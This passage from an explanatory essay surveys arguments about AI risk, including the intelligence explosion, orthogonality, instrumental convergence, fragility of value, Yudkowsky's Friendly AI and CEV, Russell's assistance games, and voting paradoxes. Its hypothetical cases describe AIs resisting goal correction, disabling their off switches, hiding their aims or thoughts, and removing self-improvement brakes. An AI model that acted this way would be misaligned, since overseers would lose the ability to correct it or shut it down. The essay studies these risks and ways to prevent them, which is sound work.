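Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a machine makes itself 10% more intelligent, and each later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before:

| Each gain compared with the last | Gains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | Never more than about 21% above the start |
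| The same | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 1,000 times the start after 73 rounds |
| A tenth larger | 10%, 11%, 12.1%, … | 1,000 times the start after 24 rounds |

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treated it as open. He had earlier compared Good's intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls faster the further it tilts. The comparison fits only the second and third rows.

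The philosopher David Thorstad expects something closer to the first row. Thorstad (2024) begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* with how much people must believe to accept the hypothesis. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence.

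Thorstad then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the remaining ideas would still be hard. One slow step, such as building a chip factory, can also hold up the whole process. Physical limits are close too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

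His last reason is that large increases in computing power seem to produce much smaller increases in intelligence. Transistor counts grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of players' strength.

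The Elo evidence is weaker than it looks because the scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead to about 100 to 1, so steady gains in rating multiply the odds of winning. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends partly on the units. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a performance measure that has consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown fast enough to be a good candidate, but human researchers and extra computing power produced much of that growth, and the cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is disputed.

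Thorstad's criticism of his opponents' evidence is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that Turing helped invent the computer while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

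Defenders can respond that growth may go much too far before it slows down. Thorstad's example of rapid growth that levels off is world population, which was 1.6 billion in 1900 and, in the forecast he cites, flattens at about 11 billion, nearly seven times as many. Likewise, a machine whose intelligence levelled off well above the human range could still be very dangerous. Thorstad accepts that others have argued that catastrophe could happen without an intelligence explosion, but says they have more to prove. If machines improve slowly, people have time to study them and rival projects to catch up, so it is less clear how one machine could take control.

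The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar distinction in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). Caplan agreed that an AI might hide its real aims until it was almost certain to win, but doubted that its abilities would grow very rapidly. Yudkowsky conceded that "only probabilities matter", so the mere possibility of a rapid rise was not enough.

### Would a superintelligence become good?

Many philosophers have thought that reason leads to morality. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it discovers theorems, and then act on them.

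Bostrom's answer was to define intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't mind any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom argued that a machine might similarly be a superb planner but lack whatever else it takes to understand moral truths fully. If so, orthogonality could be true even if everyone who fully understood moral truths would be moved to act on them.

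Steve Petersen offered a more hopeful argument in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017):

1. Goals worth giving to a superintelligence are too complicated to write down in advance, so it will have to learn them.
2. To learn them, it must reason about what its own goals are and try to make them fit together.
3. A superintelligence will see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. Its own later versions, for example, are partly different agents.
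4. So its reasoning about its goals may take other agents' goals into account, which would make it ethical reasoning.

Petersen claims only that this could happen. His argument does not cover a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, because such a machine would have little to learn. The third step is also weaker than the argument needs, because seeing that a boundary is blurred does not make anyone care about what lies beyond it. A burglar may know that property lines are a human convention and still want to steal from the neighbours. A machine could also make its own goals consistent with each other without including anyone else's.

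Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control relies on general intelligence, the kind that lets people ask whether their own goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies only on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. They concluded that the argument fails if either sense is used throughout. A superintelligence with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as counting grains of sand, and they saw no reason to expect a machine with only instrumental intelligence to surpass people in general. Badly designed instrumental AI could still do great damage, however.

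A defender can reply that instrumental intelligence can itself be general. Nobody can build AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeker, but it shows that a planner could have unlimited breadth and a fixed goal without contradiction. Such a planner could even predict what moral philosophers would say about its goal, if doing so helped it achieve that goal. Müller and Cannon are right that the two abilities occur together in people, but whether a machine would have both depends on how somebody builds it.

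The orthogonality thesis is therefore fairly secure, but only because it is a modest claim. Bostrom noted that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy any of them would be to build. It counters the view that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but gives no reason to think that one would probably have bad goals. To show that, Yudkowsky and MIRI need the claims about complexity and fragility, together with evidence about how developers actually choose a machine's goals.

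### Would most goals lead to a search for power?

Omohundro thought the argument that a robot would protect itself was obvious enough for a nine-year-old to follow. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, however, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) gives one of the better objections to Omohundro's argument. A chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of positions it searches, so more computing power would only make it search more positions and would never lead it to consider being unplugged. This is true of Deep Blue, but Omohundro was describing a system that plans its actions in the physical world. Scientific American uses the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee, which might disable its own off switch to make sure it succeeds. To plan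 a trip to the coffee shop, the robot would already need some idea of what might stop it.

Omohundro's claim is also ambiguous. *AI prediction case study 5* separates the claim that an AI could develop these drives from the claim that it very probably would, and finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

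Bostrom listed several exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with powerful rivals might have more to lose than to gain by seizing resources. But he warned that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count.

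In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test how far convergence follows from rationality alone. He asked whether an agent with randomly chosen desires would favour some kinds of action over others, and found three such biases.

Rational agents tend to favour actions that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two values, so it is the best option only about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

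They also favour actions that keep more choices open. If one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three others, the agent's favourite of the four is behind the second door three times out of four. Finally, they are somewhat inclined to keep their present desires, since a future self that wants the same things will make choices the present self would like.

Gallow did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival, self-improvement and gathering resources. An agent with random desires might like a world in which it doesn't exist just as much as one in which it does. He concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

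The bias towards keeping choices open partly supports Bostrom's argument, because staying switched on and having money usually keep more choices open. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved a related result in 2021, that in many simplified environments most reward functions make it best to keep options available. But "most" again refers to randomly chosen goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. A machine with a long-term project in the physical world would have more reason to gather resources than Gallow's average agent, while one that cared mainly about following instructions today would have less.

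### How exact would the goals have to be?

The complexity of value is a plausible claim if it means that human values have no short description. Nobody has written a short and complete account of what people want, and the failures of simple moral rules suggest that nobody will. But something that takes a long time to describe can still be fairly easy to learn. English grammar fills thick books, yet children pick it up, and language models learned it from text. If a machine could learn human values in a similar way, designers would not have to write them down.

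Yudkowsky and MIRI could reply that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A successful swindler knows what the victims care about. Learning would solve the problem of describing human values, but designers would still have to make the machine act on those values.

Fragility is more doubtful, because it depends on how values combine. Suppose a good life needs company and variety, and a machine has 100 hours to divide between them. If its designers forgot about variety, it spends all 100 hours on company.

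- If the two values multiply, an even split is worth 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the machine's plan is worth 100 × 0 = 0.
- If each contributes its square root and the two add up, an even split is worth √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 and the machine's plan is worth √100 + √0 = 10.

The same omission destroys all the value in the first case and about 29% of it in the second. MIRI's aliens, who repeat one experience endlessly, belong to the first case. Some human values seem to work like that, since no amount of comfort would make up for the loss of all consciousness. Others can partly replace one another, as when people give up some leisure for a better salary.

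The damage also depends on how much the machine controls. If it arranged only ten of the 100 hours and people arranged the rest, people could easily put the variety back. A small mistake in the goal becomes a catastrophe mainly when the machine is powerful enough to decide nearly everything and nobody can correct it. The case for extreme accuracy therefore relies heavily on the intelligence explosion and on the machine's resistance to change.

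## What would a friendly AI be built to want?

A machine's goals need to be extremely accurate if nobody can change them later. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to relax that requirement by designing an AI that would help its programmers correct its goals. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Stuart Russell later proposed a related idea: a machine that starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

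### Goals that can be wrong

Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's top-level goals, or supergoals, from the subgoals it adopts to achieve them. A sensible planner gives up a subgoal that turns out not to help, as a driver drops a planned route on hearing that the road is closed. But the planner judges its subgoals by its supergoals, and it may have nothing to judge the supergoals by.

To adapt one of Yudkowsky's examples, suppose programmers give a traffic-control AI the supergoal of moving every car at 40 miles an hour. They believe, wrongly, that accidents at this speed rarely kill anyone. When they discover the mistake, they try to change the speed to 20.

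An AI with a fixed supergoal would defend the mistake, as Omohundro's argument about goal-driven systems implies. 40 is better by its present goal, so it would refuse the change. *What is Friendly AI?* describes the same problem in a car factory, where an AI with the supergoal of painting cars green resists being switched to red. It would also resist any attempt to make its goals more flexible. An early AI would probably fail to stop its programmers, but a more capable one might succeed.

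Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its stated goals as evidence about the right goals. "Friendliness" refers to something outside the AI, like the colour of the sky, that the AI can be wrong about. Moving cars at 40 becomes a hypothesis about what is friendly, and the programmers' objection is evidence against it.

Yudkowsky gave numbers for an AI that is 90% sure that some action is friendly. It considers 100,000 equally likely cases and estimates what the programmers would say in each:

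| Programmers' verdict | Cases where the action is friendly | Cases where it is unfriendly | Chance that it is friendly, given the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Unfriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| No comment | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

If the action is moving cars at 40, a single objection from the programmers reduces the AI's confidence from 90% to 0.1%. If they say nothing, its confidence rises slightly, because they are more likely to comment on a bad action than on a good one.

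Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Disconnecting their keyboard would therefore make it less likely to achieve its goal.

But attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, which the AI interprets as an order to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If its goal is fixed, the AI ignores his protests. A crudely repaired version decides that its real goal must be his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain so that he is perfectly satisfied. A better version accepts his correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. Only the last version checks with him before acting, because it has learned that it sometimes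 misunderstands its goals and that a ten-second delay does little harm.

The AI's trust in its programmers is also partly circular, because they told it to trust them. Suppose it reads about human nature and concludes there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers have overestimated the reliability of everything they say. None of their assurances could then raise its confidence above 99.8%. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could cope with ordinary human errors, but that catching its programmers in a deliberate lie about something basic might discredit nearly everything they had taught it.

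### Learning the reasons behind a goal

External reference semantics would let the programmers correct the speed limit, but pedestrians would keep dying until somebody noticed the mistake. Yudkowsky therefore also wanted the AI to learn "shapers", the principles behind its programmers' judgments.

The programmers chose 40 miles an hour because they wanted to save lives and had a false belief about accidents. An AI that understood this could study the accident records, replace the false belief and keep the wish to save lives. It could then recommend 20 before anyone told it to.

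Shapers can also count against other shapers. Yudkowsky imagined a proposal that an AI should give half as much weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would demand a reason, because they think people should be treated differently only if they differ in a relevant way. If the reason was that these people give 90% of all mime performances, the AI could check whether that was true.

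Programmers often can't explain all their reasons for a judgment, but they can mark it as an anchor so that the AI looks for what led them to it. If they forbid something and give an argument that turns out to be bad, the AI should not immediately drop the prohibition, because they may have had a good reason that they never put into words.

It is hard to tell a principle from a prejudice. The belief about accidents is easy to handle because it is either true or false. But suppose a programmer wants to protect graves, partly out of respect for the dead and partly out of disgust at corpses. The AI has to decide whether the disgust is part of the value or a distortion of it. Yudkowsky expected it to decide using the programmer's other principles, so the answer would depend on what those were and how much weight each had.

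### Tracing errors to their causes

The most general part of the design is causal validity semantics. The AI treats its goals and code as the product of its programmers' intentions, and discounts anything introduced by error. Yudkowsky compared this to a typist who means to type "friendly", sees "frqendly" on the screen, and corrects the "q" because they didn't intend it.

If the programmers of the traffic AI mean to enter the new speed of 20 but type 200, the AI should recognise that the extra zero came from a typing error, not from their wish to save lives. Yudkowsky suggested teaching this with real typing errors. A programmer might type "Fierndly", correct it and explain what had happened, and later move on to errors of reasoning.

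The same principle should let the AI accept that its whole design is wrong. If the programmers came to regret giving it causal validity semantics, it should ideally help them replace that too.

Yudkowsky based this on a rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. But if the AI traces the causes back far enough, it finds that its programmers are products of evolution, which had no intentions, so a strict application of the rule would leave it with no valid goals. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then have no reason to follow the rule either. He wanted the AI to judge each of its principles by all the others, much as human philosophers do, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

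### Injunctions and a brake

A young AI might make a terrible mistake before learning enough to avoid it, so Yudkowsky added safeguards. An injunction is a rule that the AI applies without working out the consequences each time, like a traveller's habit of leaving early for the airport. An ethical injunction allows no exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it by mistake than for a good reason.

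Yudkowsky's main example is a rule that forbids the AI to hide its thoughts from its programmers. A young AI that thinks it has a good reason to hide them has probably gone wrong. A superintelligence might really have one, so the rule should eventually lapse, but a young AI can't be trusted to decide when. He suggested that the AI should keep following the rule until it was well above human intelligence, with a margin for error. He conceded that an AI that had stopped being friendly would probably ignore the rule anyway. The rule's main use is to have a friendly AI help its programmers prepare in case a later version goes wrong, for example by keeping a record of its thoughts that it can't alter.

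"Controlled ascent" means pausing the AI's self-improvement so that work on its friendliness can catch up. Yudkowsky described a simple brake for an AI that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. A counter alerts the programmers when the AI has made 10,000 improvements that they haven't approved. At 50,000 the AI stops improving itself, and at 51,000 it shuts down. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast AI could change a great deal in an hour.

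The brake would miss a small number of very large improvements. An AI that could read its own code might also mistake the brake for a bug and remove it, unless someone had explained its purpose. Yudkowsky called the brake makeshift, but he thought every self-improving system should have one because it was easy to build.

### What humans have in common

An AI that learned everything from its programmers might pick up their personal quirks. Yudkowsky's closing definition of friendliness was meant to prevent this. He divided each person into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the beliefs and memories that make up an individual personality. A friendly AI should base its principles on the first two layers and not on its programmers' personalities.

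He pictured superimposing the shared layer of every human. Selfish desires would mostly cancel out, because each person puts a different individual first. Altruistic desires would reinforce one another, like the light waves in a laser. He thought the AI should aim at the altruism that remained.

Yudkowsky thought a fair compromise should not always fall halfway between competing demands. If one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes sharing it equally, he thought the fair answer was half each, not three-quarters for the child who demanded more. If 95% of humanity agreed that equal shares were fair, the other 5% could not change the result by each claiming the whole solar system.

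Combining people's views works well for cancelling out simple selfishness, but not for a bias that most people share. For example, nearly everyone might give too little weight to animals, and combining their views would make that bias stronger. Yudkowsky described the theory behind his definition as "very tentative" and expected it to need correction.

### Fred and the diamond

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a new goal for the AI. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

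Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. The AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" covers four changes:

- **Knowing more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **Thinking faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler method after another week's thought.
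- **Being the people they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less of it he would be horrified by his plan. The AI should not count the murder as part of his volition.
- **Growing up together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI should not predict what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

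"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky said he wasn't assuming the wishes would agree about everything. Where they led to several different futures, the AI should keep the acceptable ones open and not choose between them.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so it differs from a simple majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act.

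He used three terms for the ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it any better, that person's volition has spread.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency. A person's volition is muddled if they would not want the banana once they had it but would complain if they didn't get it.
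- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. A medium-distance wish would make sense to him only after long education and argument, and a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought the AI should not urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, though it might stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they had. If what people would want was too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

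### Why not write a list?

A written list of values would run into the complexity problem that MIRI later described. Yudkowsky imagined human values as a sum of 245 parts, and a set of ten commandments that covers only ten of them. Even if programmers transferred those ten perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235. The commandments would also rely on a shared human psychology that the AI lacked. For example, a human student who hears "protect life" usually understands that this doesn't mean locking everyone indoors.

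A list would also preserve the errors of the people who wrote it. Many respectable people once regarded slavery as normal, and Yudkowsky expected later generations to be horrified by something people do today. He said that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

To test whether a method was fair, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to do good. He would want them to work out what they and everyone else would believe if they knew more and had thought more, rather than program in their own morality. He concluded that he should follow the same advice.

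CEV is therefore only a starting procedure, or "initial dynamic", used to find out what humanity thinks should come next. That might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky rejected a procedure that carried out each person's wishes separately, because it would leave nobody able to change the rules for everyone. People could use a collective procedure to choose an individual one, but he saw no way for them to switch from an individual procedure to a collective one.

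Yudkowsky was right that a list of values can't correct itself, but people can read a list and argue about it before anyone switches on the machine, as they can with the written constitutions that some companies now use for language models. A procedure such as CEV also has values built into it, because somebody has to decide whose wishes to include and how far to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results. CEV requires programmers to make fewer moral choices than writing a list would, but those choices could matter enormously.

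### Yudkowsky's warnings

Yudkowsky presented CEV as unfinished. He wrote that part of the essay had become obsolete within two days and that he might abandon the idea in 2005. He feared that speculation about what CEV would choose would distract people from the technical work, so he announced that members of one mailing list would have to donate $10 to his institute to speculate for 48 hours.

Yudkowsky's most serious worry was that most people might not be kind, however far the AI extrapolated their wishes. If only 20% cared about fairness to others, the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, and might vote to exclude the 20% from future decisions. He called this "a real possibility". Human wishes might also conflict too much for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to work at all.

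One possible safeguard was a Last Judge, a person who would either approve the predicted outcome or stop the AI. But a good future might shock even a tolerant judge. Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it. Such a judge could veto moral progress. Without a judge, though, people would have to trust a procedure that nobody had checked.

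He allowed the programmers to switch CEV off but not to steer it towards an outcome they liked. If it failed, they could try perhaps two other versions. Someone who kept trying new versions until one gave the answer they wanted would in effect be choosing the answer.

The calculation itself was also risky, because to predict what people would want, the AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulations became conscious. Yudkowsky hoped rougher models would be enough, but worried they might introduce systematic errors.

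He also warned people not to treat one another this way. A politician who claims to serve Fred's true wishes while Fred protests deserves no trust, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. An AI might predict better, but Fred would find it hard to tell whether it did.

### Russell's three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed three principles for beneficial machines, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

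1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

According to Wikipedia's article on *Human Compatible*, Russell meant these as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into a machine. The mathematical version is an assistance game. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) describes it as a game between a human who knows what is valuable and usually acts accordingly, and a robot that aims to maximise it without knowing what it is. The best strategy gives the robot a reason to ask questions before it acts.

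It can also give the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0.

- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it waits for an owner who always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

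The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, provided the owner's judgment is good enough. If the owner would allow half the good plans and half the bad ones, waiting is worth only 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1, and the robot would do better to act without permission. It would gain nothing by waiting if it were already certain that the plan was good.

Yudkowsky described a similar limit in 2001, which he called the Bayesian Boundary. A superintelligence would reach it once it could predict everything its programmers might say, so hearing them would give it no new information. He thought safety beyond that point would depend on whether the AI had absorbed the reasons behind their corrections. Uncertainty about goals can therefore protect people while a machine is learning, but the protection weakens as the machine becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

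The three proposals share the idea that the machine's goal lies outside it and that people provide evidence about it. They differ in what they count as the goal and as the evidence:

| Proposal | Goal | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | Altruism based on what humans have in common | Programmers' statements and the reasons behind them |
| CEV | What humanity would want after learning and reflection | Detailed models of people's minds |
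| Russell's principles | What people prefer | People's behaviour |

Russell's machine could still help Fred find his diamond. If it knew that Fred had guessed wrongly, it could infer from his choice of box A that he wanted the diamond and not the box. CEV would discount Fred's wish to kill Steve because a better-informed and less hateful Fred would reject it. A machine following Russell's three principles could protect Steve by counting his preferences too, but the principles alone don't settle the harder question of whether Fred's wish should count at all.

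Behaviour is also ambiguous. A woman who misses her train may have wanted to miss it, or she may have misread the timetable. The machine can't infer what she wanted without a theory of how people make mistakes. Yudkowsky's AI needed one too, to separate its programmers' principles from their errors.

### The missing algorithm

None of these texts contains an algorithm that someone could run to produce a friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* includes diagrams and worked probabilities, but its most important steps require an AI that can already understand sentences, study its programmers' reasoning and judge its own code. Yudkowsky did not explain how to program those abilities or how the AI should compare shapers.

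Yudkowsky openly acknowledged the same gap in CEV. His essay describes what the right program should achieve, but not how to write one. He wrote that the AI would take its knowledge of Fred's brain, do "something complicated" and produce Fred's volition. He joked that somebody could call a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves.

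Russell comes closest, because an assistance game is an exact mathematical problem. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* explains that a machine that solved it would be guaranteed to benefit people. But the simplest version has only one human, who acts roughly in line with their own preferences. To use an assistance game in a real city, developers would still have to specify which preferences people might have, how their mistakes affect their behaviour, and what the machine should do when different people's preferences conflict.

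## Do human values agree enough to give a machine one goal?

Russell's simplest assistance game avoids conflicts between people by having only one human. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's plan to follow what a wiser humanity would want, has to combine the wishes of billions. Some critics say that nobody can do this fairly, or work out what wiser people would wish for. Others think wishes are the wrong place to start, or worry about who would build the machine. Some of these objections apply only to CEV as Yudkowsky described it in 2004, while others apply to any attempt to derive one goal from everybody.

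### A vote with no winner

Suppose a machine has to decide what to build on an empty plot for three neighbours:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

Suppose a machine must build a park, a library or a pool for Ann, Ben and Cara. Ann and Cara prefer the park to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the park. Whichever one the machine builds, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Voting in stages doesn't help, because the order decides the winner. The pool wins if they first choose between the park and the library, but the park wins if they first choose between the library and the pool.

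In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule fully solves the problem. Suppose a rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. Arrow's theorem shows that it can't also meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
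- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each person's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0, but it breaks the second condition. In the example, every option gets 3 points. If Ben then decides he prefers the park to the pool, the park gets 4 points, the library 3 and the pool 2. The park now beats the library, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

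AI companies already face this problem, because they often train language models on many people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this standard method amounts to a Borda count.

The theorem is about voting rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so it might not apply to idealised preferences if wiser people's rankings fit together. Suppose three people are choosing a speed limit, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite. The middle person's favourite then beats every other limit in a majority vote. But nobody has shown that learning and reflection would make people's views about everything fit together in this way.

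Unlike voting rules, CEV doesn't have to rank every option, so the AI can decline to act where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. That works well if people can settle the matter themselves later, but badly if doing nothing is what everyone likes least, as it would be if Ann, Ben and Cara all hated the empty plot.

### Putting numbers on preferences

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone feels, although Yudkowsky wanted CEV to take that into account. The economist John Harsanyi had proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to show how to do this. It assumes that each person, and the machine, has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. If the machine must also prefer any option that everybody prefers, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

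U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Suppose the neighbours' utilities are:

| | Park | Library | Pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

The library wins. But if all of Cara's numbers were doubled, they would still describe the same choices by her, including choices between gambles. The totals would then be 18, 16 and 23, and the pool would win. Harsanyi proposed equal weights, arguing that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being each person. Equal weights don't settle whether 10 for Cara means as much as 10 for Ann.

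People do make some comparisons of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who would find a mask inconvenient and someone else who would become severely ill without it. Nearly everyone would give priority to preventing the illness. A rough scale can also rule out options. If Cara's numbers should count for between one and two times their face value, the park never has the highest total, so the machine could discard it and let the neighbours choose between the other two options.

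*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, reporting that in models of alignment with several people, no single objective can satisfy all of them. This is less damaging than it sounds, because no government satisfies everyone either. The lack of a common scale for comparing people's preferences is a bigger problem. It affects any design that adds those preferences up, including a version of Russell's machine that serves a whole city. Designers have to choose the scale themselves because the preferences don't provide one.

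### Would wiser people agree?

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and permanently given it their own values. Most people today would consider the result a tragedy, especially because the Greeks accepted slavery. Our present values are probably far from perfect too, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggested an approach like CEV.

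The philosophers Robert Boyles and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin answered them in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly* (2020). They argued that programmers would have to supply endlessly many conditions of the form "if people knew this" or "if people had thought about that". They also objected that nobody can say which ideal values these conditions are supposed to produce, or why they would produce them.

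A program might not need a list of conditions. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. Someone who knows the friend can imagine what the friend would say if told this, and bring the lemonade, without storing a rule for every combination of drinks. Similarly, a machine with a good enough model of a person's mind could change one belief in the model and see what followed.

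The complaint about ideal values is harder to answer. Supporters of CEV can say that the method exists because nobody knows the right answer in advance, just as people use a calculator because they don't know the sum. But people can test a calculator on sums they can do themselves, whereas few moral questions have an answer that everyone accepts and could use to check the machine. Knowing more may also fail to make people better, since a racist who learned a great deal of history might still be a racist.

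Another difficulty is that the result may depend on the order in which people learn things, even if they end up with the same information. Suppose Nadia thinks it is wrong to make animals suffer for pleasure, but sees nothing wrong with eating bacon. If she visits a pig farm first, she may give up bacon, and later dismiss a philosopher's arguments against animal rights as excuses. If she reads the philosopher first, she may decide that animal suffering hardly matters, and the farm will trouble her much less.

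Yudkowsky accepted that different possible future versions of Fred, the man in his examples, would probably write different AIs. He proposed that the machine act only on what those versions have in common. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, without knowing what each person would say. He hoped that this would be enough for "emergency first aid", since people's wishes are most likely to agree where the need is most obvious. This approach is safe but could limit CEV severely, because the machine can make fewer decisions the more people's values depend on the order in which they learn things.

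This objection is strongest against the 2004 version of CEV because that version gets its goal from changes in people that haven't happened. A design based on what people want today avoids the objection, but the same kind of design in ancient Greece would have preserved slavery.

### Goertzel's repair

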